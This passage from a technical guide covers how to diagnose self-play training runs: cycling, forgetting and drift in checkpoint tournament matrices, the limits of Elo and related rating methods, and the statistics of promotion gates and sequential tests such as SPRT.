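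They argue that sampling loses mainly short-term detail, and that a coarse grid can be easier to read than a full one. This is reasonable for slow trends, but sampling can completely hide a cycle. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays rock for ten generations, paper for ten and scissors for ten. Checkpoints taken every thirty generations would all play the same move, so their matrix would look like a plateau. Adding a few closely spaced checkpoints from one part of the run would reveal the switching.

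In Miconi and Channon's grid, each column is a champion from population 1 and each row is a champion from population 2. A dark mark means the champion from population 1 won. Each column therefore shows how one champion did against every opponent, which they call its competitive profile.

In one of Miconi and Channon's runs, most columns after the twelfth look much alike. They take this as a sign that population 1 had settled on one type of creature and was only making small adjustments to it. The exceptions were columns 31 and 46, whose champions beat the opponents in rows 41 to 43, which no other champion in population 1 could do. In reinforcement learning, a block of similar columns would likewise suggest that play has converged, although two policies can beat the same opponents in different ways.

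A light mark immediately to the right of a dark one means that a champion from population 1 lost to an opponent its predecessor had beaten. A dark mark immediately above a light one means the same for population 2, because later generations are higher up. Miconi and Channon call these breakdowns in the arms race, and each is a case of forgetting. Some last for one sample and others for the rest of the run. If each cell records a single game, a brief breakdown may be due to chance.

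In the same run, the champion in row 11 of population 2 beat every champion that population 1 produced, including the later ones. Yet from the twelfth sample onwards, population 1 was winning the matches between contemporaries, because population 2 had replaced an almost ideal champion with a worse one.

Miconi and Channon explain this by overspecialisation. Selection depended only on how much closer to the cube a creature finished than the other population's current champion. A new creature in population 2 scored slightly higher against that one opponent and replaced the old champion. Population 1 then evolved creatures that beat this specialist but would still have lost to the old champion. Nobody could have detected population 2's loss from the run's own win record, because the old champion no longer played. An engineer with saved checkpoints could go back to the old champion.

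In a second run, the same kind of loss had a different cause. Around sample 25, a dark vertical stripe and a dark horizontal stripe meet at the diagonal and form a wedge. The vertical stripe marks a successful new type of creature in population 1, and the horizontal stripe marks a champion in population 2 that lost to a wide range of opponents. According to Miconi and Channon, no member of population 2 could beat the new creature, so the one that lost to it by the least became champion, even though it did poorly against almost everyone else.

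A sudden row of bad results therefore does not by itself show that something went wrong in that agent's own training. If its opponent's results changed at the same point, the agent may have adapted to a new style of play and lost its other skills.

### When the matrix has no clear pattern

Real matrices are often messier than the three examples above. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) collected 22 published plots. Eight showed smooth progress, four were almost uniform, and ten were an irregular patchwork of lines and rectangles, which Cartlidge and Bullock call tartan. None showed the regular diagonal bands that a textbook cycle should produce.

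The rectangles come from periods in which neither side changes. If one population's champions play rock for five generations and the other's play it for ten, every match between them is a draw, and the plot contains a uniform block of five by ten cells. Some researchers had taken such plots as evidence of cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock tested this interpretation with three simulations of rock-paper-scissors, each with two populations and 256 generations.

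In the first simulation, each player had a fixed probability of playing rock, paper or scissors, and mutation changed these probabilities by modest amounts. The populations went through a full cycle about every 40 generations. The CIAO plot showed diagonal bands, which became obvious after some blurring and edge detection.

The players in the second simulation were small programs that chose each move based on the opponent's previous moves. A single mutation could change a player's behaviour completely or not at all. The populations still cycled, but at irregular intervals, and the plot showed a tartan pattern.

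The third simulation used the same programs and mutations but removed selection, so every player had an equal chance of reproducing whatever its score. The two populations drifted at random without adapting to each other, but the plot was still tartan. A tartan matrix is therefore evidence against steady progress, but it can't show whether the agents are cycling in response to each other or drifting at random.

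Telling the irregular cycle from random drift took information about how the agents played. Cartlidge and Bullock marked every generation in which population A's best player mostly chose paper or population B's best player mostly chose rock. In the irregular cycle, A always turned to paper after B turned to rock, although on two of eight occasions A turned to paper without B having done so. Under random drift, the same events came in no particular order. Nolfi and Floreano similarly supported their claim that their robots cycled by watching the robots as well as plotting the square. In all ten runs, they saw the predators drop and rediscover the same two kinds of strategy.

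Drift may occur in self-play with neural networks. If the games no longer provide a useful learning signal, noise in the updates can still change the policy, and some of those changes will affect which checkpoints beat which. Fixing drift would mean restoring the signal, whereas a cycling agent already has a signal and needs a wider range of opponents.

### The dominance tournament

Stanley and Miikkulainen's robot duels took too long for a full master tournament. Each of their 33 runs already needed between five and ten days on the computers of the time, almost all of it for playing games. They used a dominance tournament, which plays far fewer matches and reduces a run to a list of milestones. In each generation, the champions of the two populations play 288 games, and the winner becomes the generation champion. The rest of the procedure is recursive:

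- The first dominant strategy, *d*₁, is the generation champion of the first generation.
- A later generation champion becomes the next dominant strategy, *d*ⱼ, if it beats every earlier one from *d*₁ to *d*ⱼ₋₁ in a 288-game comparison.

A candidate drops out at its first defeat. Thirteen runs with Stanley and Miikkulainen's main method reached an average of about 15 dominance levels in 500 generations. A run that ends at level 15 needs at most 7,500 comparisons with earlier dominant strategies, plus 500 to choose the generation champions. Playing all 500 champions against each other would take 124,750 comparisons.

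The levels in these runs reflected real differences in strength. A network one level above another won on average about 50 more of their 288 games than the lower one. The margin was about 100 games at a distance of five levels, 150 at ten and 200 at fifteen. If no games were drawn, those margins correspond to win rates of about 59%, 67%, 76% and 85%. The definition guarantees only that a dominant strategy beats the earlier ones, not that the margin grows with distance. In this experiment the margin did grow, as in the first table above.

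Stanley and Miikkulainen also object to the master tournament on principle. If strategy A beats 499 of 500 opponents and strategy B beats 498, A ranks higher even if B beats A in a direct match. This is a fair objection to adding up wins, but the matrix still shows who beat whom. It also isn't obvious that the direct match should decide the ranking. Miconi gives the example of a player Z that can beat only A, while A beats everyone else. In a dominance tournament, if A were the first dominant strategy, Z would become the second. No later strategy could be added, because no other strategy can beat A, so the weakest player would end up at the top of the list.

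The short list also omits most of what a matrix can show about a stall. An agent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors reaches level 2 with paper and stays there, because scissors loses to rock and rock loses to paper. The list may also stop growing on a plateau, so a cycle and a plateau can look the same. The list doesn't show forgetting either, because it doesn't record which candidates failed or which opponents beat them.

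Long gaps between dominant strategies are also hard to interpret because each new dominant strategy has to beat more predecessors than the last, so the gaps tend to lengthen even while the agent keeps improving. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's runs, new dominant strategies appeared often in the first 200 generations and less often afterwards.

A stalled run can also climb several levels by luck. Suppose that all its strategies are equally strong and every comparison is a coin toss. A candidate then beats all *j* dominant strategies with probability 1/2^*j*, so the next level takes 2^*j* generations on average. Getting from level 1 to level 9 takes 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 510 generations on average, so nine levels in a 500-generation run would be weak evidence of progress. Reaching level 15 by coin tosses would take nearly 33,000 generations, so luck is not a plausible explanation for Stanley and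 Miikkulainen's result.

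## What does a single rating hide?

Most teams reduce a tournament matrix to one number per checkpoint, usually an Elo rating. A plot of these ratings against generations is easy to read, but the ratings can climb steadily while the agent is cycling.

### From win rates to Elo points

Elo ratings rest on the Bradley-Terry model. Each player *i* has a positive strength *s*ᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). The odds of winning, the probability of a win divided by that of a loss, are then *s*ᵢ/*s*ⱼ. Elo writes each strength as a power of ten, *s* = 10^(*r*/400), where *r* is the rating. Substituting this into the model gives

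P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)/400)).

Only the difference between two ratings matters. A lead of 400 points means 10 to 1 odds of winning, and in Unity's example a player rated 2100 beats one rated 1800 in 85% of games. A win rate *p* corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points, which is 35 points for 55%, 70 for 60% and 147 for 70%.

The model also assumes that these gaps add up. If A is 35 points ahead of B and B is 35 ahead of C, A must be 70 ahead of C. This is a stronger condition than transitivity, which requires only that A beats C.

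Elo ratings also hide the draw rate, because a draw counts as half a win. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) therefore adds Davidson's extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts wins, draws and losses separately.

### Running and fitted ratings

A running rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*) after every training game, where *S* is the result, *E* is the result predicted from the ratings and *K* sets the size of the step. With *K* = 16 and two players at 1200, the winner moves to 1208 and the loser to 1192. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that this update is one step of gradient descent on a logistic regression. The update takes almost no computation, but the rating it produces depends on *K*, on the order of the games and on which opponents the training program happened to select.

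Fitted ratings are the ratings that best explain all the results of a separately played tournament. DeepMind's AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), fitted ratings to games between training iterations and a baseline program, such as the chess engine Stockfish. It fixed the baseline's rating at a published value. The fixed rating is necessary because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes none of the predictions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) used the same procedure for MuZero, AlphaZero's successor.

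Fixing a baseline agent's rating does not make ratings from different tournaments comparable. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets its baseline agent at 1000 but warns that Elo is highly sensitive to which other agents are in the pool. It also reports a direct match in 19 × 19 Go, in which its method won every game against AlphaZero. That result is clearer than any rating because no finite rating gap corresponds to a 100% win rate.

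Fitting ratings to a full tournament also discards information. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the fitted ratings reproduce each player's total score when every pair plays equally often. The ratings may not reproduce the result of any particular match, because very different matrices of match results can have the same totals.

### How a chain of matches inflates a rating

Suppose a promotion gate accepts each new checkpoint after it wins 55% of its games against the last one. Each promotion adds about 35 points, so after twenty promotions the latest checkpoint is rated about 700 points above the first. That gap predicts that the latest would win 98% of its games against the first, but the two have never played each other. If the latest actually wins 75% of those games, the real gap is 191 points, and the other 500 or so come from adding up results between consecutive checkpoints. This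 can happen if each checkpoint has partly learned to exploit its predecessor's weaknesses.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove a general version of this. If only one path of matches connects each pair of players, as in a chain, the long-run rating gap between two players is the sum of the gaps along their path. They also prove that unless the gaps in the true win rates add up exactly, at least two match schedules lead to different final ratings, no matter how many games the players complete.

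In the five-checkpoint cycle from the previous section, each checkpoint beats its predecessor 60% of the time. If only consecutive checkpoints play each other, C5 is rated 282 points above C1, which predicts that it will win 84% of their games. It wins 40% when they play directly. If every pair plays, all five checkpoints get the same rating. Playing more games between consecutive checkpoints would make the 282-point estimate more precise but no more accurate.

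In a correct training run, the Elo rating "should steadily increase", according to Unity's documentation, but it will also rise steadily for a cycling agent that plays only recent versions of itself. When opponents are chosen according to results, as in prioritised fictitious self-play, the match schedule keeps changing, and Hamilton and colleagues point out that the ratings may then never settle. A team can reduce the inflation from cycling by including matches between distant checkpoints in the fit, especially the first against the last.

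### The Leiden experiments

*Searching by learning* (Wang, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Leiden University, compared ratings from training with ratings from a tournament held afterwards. It used the same small-scale AlphaZero runs that *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* used to compare losses with ratings. The games were Othello, Connect Four and Gobang (four stones in a row), on 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards.

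Wang trained agents to minimise the policy loss, the value loss, their sum or their product, with eight runs per objective. For each game and board size, the 32 final players and one random player then played a round robin of 20 games per pair.

In 6 × 6 Othello, training ratings rose much faster for agents that minimised the sum or the product, but agents that minimised the value loss alone had clearly the highest tournament ratings. In 5 × 5 Othello, training ratings rose fastest for agents that minimised the policy loss, but tournament ratings differed little between the methods.

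Agents from different runs had never played each other during training, so each run had its own rating scale. A steep curve showed that an agent had become much stronger than its own earlier versions, which may have been weak. Wang concludes that training ratings are not comparable between runs and recommends comparing players by tournament ratings.

Wang still considers the training rating good for checking whether a run is working at all. The cycling example gives reason to doubt this, and the Leiden tournament couldn't settle the question because it included only final players. *Impartial Games* (2022) leaves a similar question open. Its AlphaZero-style Nim agents generally gained rating as they trained. The paper treats this as a robust sign of improvement within the self-play pool, though it acknowledges that the ratings are relative to that pool. Whether the sign is robust depends on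 how often distant checkpoints played each other.

### How a cycle disappears

Suppose checkpoint A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of games. Every checkpoint wins 70% of its games against one opponent and 30% against the other, so all three have the same total score. The fit gives them equal ratings and predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, just as it would for three identical checkpoints.

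Other common rating systems have the same limitation. As *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) explains, Glicko and TrueSkill also give each player a single number for skill.

Balduzzi and colleagues separate what a rating can express from what it can't. Their method has three steps.

1. Convert each win rate *p* to log-odds, *a* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A win rate of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.85 and 30% becomes −0.85.
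2. Average each row, counting the diagonal as zero. The average *r*ᵢ is the checkpoint's rating, and multiplying it by 174 converts it to Elo points.
3. Subtract the rating difference from each cell. This leaves the cyclic remainder, *c*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢⱼ − (*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ).

For the ring, the log-odds are as follows.

| Log-odds | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0 |
| B | −0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
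| C | 0.85 | −0.85 | 0 | 0 |

All the ratings are zero, so the remainder is the entire matrix. Each match differs from Elo's prediction by 0.85 in log-odds, or 147 Elo points. Elo can fit a matrix exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every triangle of players, and here they add up to 2.54.

Most runs will fall somewhere in between. Suppose C2 beats C1 in 70% of games, C3 beats C2 in 70%, and C3 and C1 break even. The row averages are −0.28, 0 and 0.28, which puts C3 98 points above C1 and predicts a 64% win rate. Using only the two matches between neighbours would give 294 points and 84%. The remainder accounts for two thirds of the matrix, measured by the sum of the squared log-odds. (A standard Elo fit gives slightly different ratings from these averages when the remainder isn't zero. In this case the gap would be 94 points.)

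Balduzzi and colleagues found a real example among Go programs. They fitted ratings to eight programs, including the older program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network and one with a policy network.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Multidimensional Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo against policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
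| Zen against value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Multidimensional Elo, the paper's extension, adds a short list of numbers for each player to approximate what the single rating misses, and it predicts all three favourites correctly. It used three numbers per player here instead of one, so a closer fit is partly to be expected.

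*Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) instead groups the departures from Elo's predictions into a small table of categories that counter one another, and updates the table as games come in. This table may be easier to compare with recordings of play than a list of abstract coordinates.

A report on a training run should give the ratings along with the cyclic remainder's typical size in Elo points, its share of the squared log-odds, and the pairs where it is largest. The share alone can mislead because both parts of the matrix are small on a plateau, so the share mostly measures noise. Win rates of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so they need a small correction before this calculation, such as adding half a win to each side.

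Too few games can make a tournament appear to have cycles when it has none. *Game Arena* (2026), which ranks language models by their play against each other, checked for this in 31,472 games of the social-deduction game Werewolf. The full data contained no cycles. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, compared with 0.05 in samples of the original size. A team can resample its own tournament in the same way before deciding that a run is cycling.

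### Misranking without a cycle

*On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can misrank players even when the game is perfectly transitive. In its example, player 1 narrowly beats players 2 and 3, and player 2 beats player 3 almost every time. *Game Arena*, by contrast, treats the strict ordering of its models as an ideal condition for Elo.

Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 51% of games each, and player 2 beats player 3 in 99%. Player 1 then averages 1.02 wins per round and player 2 averages 1.48. The fit ranks player 2 first and predicts that it beats player 1 in about 67% of games, although it actually wins 49%. The same could happen with checkpoints if one beats weak opponents almost every time and another narrowly beats every opponent.

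The cyclic remainder is large in this example even though there is no cycle. A large remainder is therefore evidence that Elo fits badly, but the team still has to check the matrix for checkpoints that beat one another in a ring.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength *u* and a consistency *v*. In a transitive game, the log-odds that *i* beats *j* are *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ). The stronger player is always the favourite, and a consistent player rarely loses to weaker opponents or beats stronger ones. If every *v* is 1, the formula reduces to Elo.

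The method was tested by hiding 20% of the match-ups in a range of games and predicting them from the rest. Averaged over all the games, it predicted better than both Elo and multidimensional Elo, which uses more parameters. On randomly generated games, which contained only noise, the extra parameters led to overfitting.

The method was also applied to human games. Chess between strong players on Lichess came out fully transitive when the analysis included only pairs with more than 80 games. StarCraft II looked less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair.

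### Nash averaging and α-Rank

Adding a copy of a player to the pool also changes Elo ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues start with three players, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 99% of the time, so every player's average log-odds of winning is zero. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to 1.15 and lowers A's to −1.15, because B beats C and A loses to it. B is now rated 400 Elo points above A, although A still beats B 99% of the time.

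A stalled run produces such copies by itself. If the program saves a checkpoint every hour, a ten-hour plateau adds ten nearly identical policies to the tournament, which raises the rating of any checkpoint that happens to beat their style.

Their solution, Nash averaging, treats the choice of checkpoint as a game. Two imaginary players each choose a mixture of checkpoints, and the payoff is the average log-odds of one mixture beating the other. The method finds the equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly and scores every checkpoint against that mixture. In the ring with two copies of C, A and B each get a third of the weight, each copy of C gets a sixth, and all four scores are zero. If Elo fits the matrix exactly, the highest-rated checkpoint gets all the weight, or checkpoints tied for the highest rating share it equally.

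This method assumes a two-player zero-sum game and a pool with enough variety, since it can't account for opponents outside the pool. It also assumes that the strongest mixture is the right standard. The scores can jump after a small change in the data. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a slight increase in the transitive part of a matrix shifts the weight from an even split between two players to just one of them. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes another method whose ratings don't change when copies of existing players enter the pool.

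*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) uses a model of evolution instead. For a symmetric two-player game, the model starts with every member of a population using the same checkpoint. Occasionally one member switches to another checkpoint, and members then tend to copy whoever does better. The new checkpoint either takes over the population or disappears before the next switch. If the two checkpoints are equally good, the new one takes over a population of 50 with probability 1/50. A checkpoint's score is the share of time, in the long run, that the whole population uses it.

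α-Rank also works for games with more than two players and games that aren't zero-sum. It assumes that switches are rare, and it needs a value for α, which controls how strongly members prefer the better scorer. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend increasing α until the ranking stops changing. At very high values only the winner of each match matters, so 51% counts almost as much as 99% and a few lucky games can change the ranking. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) addresses uncertain results by ranking players across a set of plausible matrices.

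Like Elo, both methods give three checkpoints equal scores whether the checkpoints are identical or beat one another in a symmetric ring, so neither method can replace the cyclic remainder for diagnosing a stall.

### Where cycles occur

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles are concentrated at middling levels of skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the variety of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the top because few strategies survive against the best play, and narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everyone.

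The argument for the wide middle is that players can exchange information through their moves. Two strategies can identify each other by their opening moves and then play so that a prearranged one wins. If each player can send *n* bits before the result is settled, 2^*n* strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle that contains them all. In Go, this cycle has at least 2^1000 strategies. Such strategies are artificial and weak, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that training will encounter them.

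The experiments covered nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board. For most games, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 agents by varying a search program's depth and random seed, and included some that tried to lose. They then found the equilibrium mixture, removed its members as the top cluster and repeated this on the remaining agents. In all nine games, the largest clusters were of middling strength. Games designed for theoretical study, such as Blotto, in which players divide troops between battlefields, did not show this pattern.

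The choice of agents may have contributed to the result. Varying the search depth produces agents at graded levels of strength, and agents that try to lose supply the lowest levels. A learning algorithm may produce a different set of strategies.

Czarnecki and colleagues also simulated training on these sets of agents. At each step they replaced the oldest member of a population with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size reached the strongest agents in almost every experiment. No population size was enough in the disc game, an artificial, entirely cyclic game.

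If the hypothesis holds for a training run, the cyclic remainder should grow and then shrink as the agent improves. Calculating the remainder separately for early, middle and late checkpoints tests this. A large remainder in the middle is not a concern if later checkpoints still beat much earlier ones by growing margins. If the remainder stays large and those margins stop growing, a larger and more varied opponent pool is a sensible next step. A small remainder late in the run is harder to interpret, because an agent stuck on a plateau would also produce one.

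## When is a difference between two checkpoints real?

Matrices and ratings are both calculated from win rates over a limited number of games. Two equally strong checkpoints will rarely split a match exactly, so a team can mistake luck for progress. It can also miss slow progress if the match is too short.

### The error on one win rate

If a checkpoint wins each game independently with probability *p*, its win rate over *n* games has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95% of measured win rates fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The table gives this 95% margin for two equal players.

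| Games | 95% margin, percentage points | Same margin in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±69 |
| 200 | ±6.9 | ±48 |
| 400 | ±4.9 | ±34 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±22 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±7 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games, so detecting small differences requires very long matches. In *Towards Understanding Chinese Checkers with Heuristics, Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) compared two simple scripted players over 20,000 games. One won 9,908 games and the other 9,766, with 326 draws, and the researchers called the first player slightly better. But the gap of 142 wins is about one standard error, and two equal players would produce a gap at least that large in roughly three out of ten such matches.

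Draws make the same superiority harder to detect, because they shrink a checkpoint's lead faster than they shrink the margin of error. If a draw counts as half a win and a share *d* of the *n* games ends in draws, the standard error for equal players is √((1 − *d*)/(4*n*)). With a draw rate of 50%, the margin for 200 games falls from about 7 points to 5. A checkpoint that wins 60% of the decisive games scores 60% if there are no draws and 55% if half the games are draws, so its lead over an even score falls from 10 points to 5.

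### Pairing the games

Swapping sides makes a comparison fairer and can also reduce noise. If a position strongly favours White, each checkpoint will usually win one game of a side-swapped pair. A checkpoint's total score for the pair then varies less than its total for two unrelated games.

NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260504-0631* (2026), a page from a site that tests new versions of the chess engine Stockfish, shows how large this effect can be. It records 364,768 games between two versions, or 182,384 pairs. About half the games were draws. One version won both games in only about 2,200 pairs, whereas unrelated games with the same win rates would have produced about 24,000. The variance per pair was less than half that of unrelated games, so pairing improved precision more than doubling the number of games would have.

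Card games allow a similar method, in which the players replay the same deal with the hands exchanged. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* used each evaluation seed, which fixes the random events, for two matches with the teams swapped. In one comparison of 1,000 pairs, each team won one match in 557 pairs, compared with about 490 expected if the matches were unrelated. Pairing reduced the variance by only about 14%, so researchers should measure the benefit in their own game. They should also compute the error bar with each pair as one observation, because the two matches in a pair are not independent.

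Shared starting positions also help when two checkpoints each play a common opponent. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference.

Using the same starting states for every checkpoint comparison favours candidates that happen to suit them. In *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023) trained policies for tasks such as route planning by having them compete with an earlier version. A candidate replaced the best earlier policy if its total result on one fixed set of starting states was better by any amount. The candidate could still be worse on other starting states.

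### Many comparisons and false winners

If all 20 checkpoints in a tournament are equally strong, a test with a 5% error rate will find a difference in nine or ten of the 190 pairs on average. Keeping the chance of any false difference in the matrix near 5% requires a stricter test for each pair, which raises the margin at 200 games per pair from 7 points to about 13.

Very short records are especially prone to false alarms. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026), the training program for the Go agent QZero keeps the latest ten results against each earlier network. The agent will win three or fewer of ten games against an equally strong network about 17% of the time. With dozens of earlier networks, several of these records could look like forgetting by chance.

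Pooling cells can give a less noisy answer to a broader question. Among 20 checkpoints, 16 pairs are four steps apart, and at 200 games per pair they supply 3,200 games. The margin of error on the average win rate at that distance is under 2 points, small enough to reveal a modest trend that no single cell could establish.

When you pick the checkpoint with the highest win rate from a list, that win rate also tends to be higher than the checkpoint's true win rate. Suppose 20 equally strong checkpoints each play 200 games against a fixed opponent of the same strength. The highest of the 20 win rates will be nearly 57% on average. If the top checkpoint plays again from new starting positions, its expected win rate is 50%.

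A confirmation match removes this bias if its games played no part in the selection. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used one while evolving search algorithms written by language models. Candidates competed against a fixed opponent until the population stopped improving. The winner then had to pass an independent confirmation tournament before it became the fixed opponent for the next stage. A false winner would have done lasting harm, because all later candidates would have trained and competed against it.

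The GuanDan experiments used three separate sets of paired seeds: 40 pairs to screen out clearly harmful checkpoints, 200 to confirm the choice, and 1,000 that remained untouched until the selection was over. A team can treat a suspicious cell in a matrix the same way, replaying that matchup from new starts before deciding that the agent has forgotten something.

### Promotion gates from Samuel to KataGo

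Arthur Samuel's checkers program had a form of promotion gate in 1959. Two versions, Alpha and Beta, played each other. After each move, Alpha adjusted its formula for scoring positions, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when play stopped, Beta received Alpha's formula. Otherwise Alpha received a black mark, and after a set number, usually three, the program set the leading coefficient in Alpha's formula to zero to get it out of a possible dead end. One game is a very noisy test, since an Alpha no better than Beta would pass about half the time.

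AlphaGo Zero's gate used much more evidence. After every 1,000 training steps, a new checkpoint played 400 games against the best network so far and had to win more than 55% of them to replace it. DeepMind set the threshold above 50% to avoid promoting networks that had just been lucky. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022), a later Go paper, used nearly the same rule, promoting checkpoints that won at least 55% of their games.

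The open-source Go program KataGo has a looser gate. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), a candidate needs only 100 wins in 200 games. The table shows the calculated probability that each gate would promote a candidate, given the candidate's true win rate against the current network.

| True win rate | AlphaGo Zero: more than 55% of 400 games | KataGo: at least 100 of 200 games |
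|---|---|---|
| 45% | Almost never | 9% |
| 48% | 0.2% | 31% |
| 50% | 2% | 53% |
| 52% | 11% | 74% |
| 55% | 48% | 93% |
| 60% | 98% | Over 99% |

AlphaGo Zero's promotion rule rejects nearly all candidates that are only as strong as the current player, but also most that are slightly stronger. A candidate with a true win rate of 52% would pass only about 12% of the time, even if a score of exactly 55% were enough for promotion.

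A strict gate can therefore make training look stalled. If every candidate has a true win rate of 52% against the current network, the first promotion takes nine or ten attempts on average. The log then contains a row of rejections, even though each rejected candidate was better than the current network. Training usually continues between attempts, so later candidates may be further ahead and pass sooner. But until one passes, the old network keeps generating the training games, which can slow learning.

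A stalled run can still produce promotions by chance. If candidates that are only as strong as the current best pass 2% of the time, 100 of them will produce two promotions on average, and each promotion inflates a rating built from a chain of matches. In *Score vs. Winrate*, the generation number rises only when a candidate passes, so a graph with generations on the horizontal axis would not show how long a stall lasted. Training steps or games are a better choice for that axis.

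That project also trained its networks to maximise the final score but promoted them based on how many games they won. A candidate could improve at its training objective and still fail the gate, for instance if it won by larger margins but no more often.

AlphaZero had no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* describes a single network that DeepMind updated continually, always using the latest version to generate games. This avoids the delay a gate causes, but a worse policy can replace a better one with no rejection in the log, so a separate checkpoint tournament is more important. In initial experiments by Liu and colleagues, changing the threshold or removing the gate made little difference to their agents' win rates against human players, though they leave open whether such changes could matter more in other settings.

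### Greedy play, sampling and search

A match result also depends on how the policies choose their moves. During training, AlphaGo Zero added noise to its search and sampled its first 30 moves to keep the games varied. In gate matches, it searched as much as in training but always played the move its search had visited most often. KataGo's gate also removes the noise and the random opening moves, and makes move selection less random. Its gate games used a fixed search of 300 positions per move for the first two days of the main run, and 400 after that.

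Sampling tests the policy as it behaves in training, including its occasional bad moves. QZero samples every move in its evaluation games during training. Greedy play, which always takes the most probable action, is closer to the policy's strongest play, but it can exaggerate a tiny change. If two actions have probabilities of 51% and 49%, a small update can reverse their order and change every greedy game that reaches that position. Greedy play can also ruin a policy that needs to be unpredictable. A policy that plays rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each is almost at equilibrium, but its greedy version always plays rock.

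Search can affect playing strength far more than the difference between neighbouring checkpoints does. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* cites ratings of 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network alone and 5,185 for the same program with search. A match between checkpoints with unequal search budgets would therefore mostly measure the difference in budgets. Even when both checkpoints have the same budget, its size can change which one ranks higher. If training has improved only the value network, a match between the raw policies will show no gain, but a match with search may show a large one.

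### Stopping a match early

A fixed-length match wastes games when one checkpoint is clearly better. *Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) describes a gate that recalculates a 95% confidence interval for the challenger's win rate as the match goes on. The match ends when the whole interval lies above or below 50%. If the interval becomes narrower than 10 percentage points first, which takes about 400 games near an even score, the current network remains.

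According to the paper, this does not give exactly 95% confidence. Each check is another chance for random variation to look like a real difference. For two equal players, five evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false difference from 5% to about 14%, and 20 checks raise it to about 25%.

Chess programmers use the sequential probability ratio test, which takes repeated checking into account. It works as follows.

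1. Choose two hypotheses, for example that the candidate wins 50% of its games or that it wins 55%.
2. After each game, divide the probability of the result under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first, and add the logarithm to a running total. A win adds ln(0.55/0.50), or 0.095. A loss adds ln(0.45/0.50), or −0.105.
3. Accept the second hypothesis if the total reaches 2.94 and the first if it reaches −2.94. Otherwise play another game.

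For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05). In this example, a candidate with a true win rate of 55% passes about 95% of the time, after roughly 530 games on average. A fixed-length match would need about 1,080 games for the same error rates. AlphaGo Zero's 400-game gate would reject that candidate more often than not.

Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, applied the test to matches between networks. Its code, in Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, treats draws as a third result with its own probability under each hypothesis. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes a more general version that estimates unknown quantities from the results. Its hypotheses are in normalised Elo, which measures a lead relative to the random variation between games.

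A new version can pass such a test without being better. In the 364,768-game Stockfish test, a programmer had removed a limit from a formula, and the new version won 94,115 games and lost 94,250. It passed because the hypotheses were a loss of 1.75 points and a gain of 0.25, and the measured difference works out to about −0.26 points, which is closer to the second. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, stresses that the test only indicates which of the two values is closer. That result was enough to accept simpler code, but a team looking for progress needs hypotheses that separate a real gain from no change.

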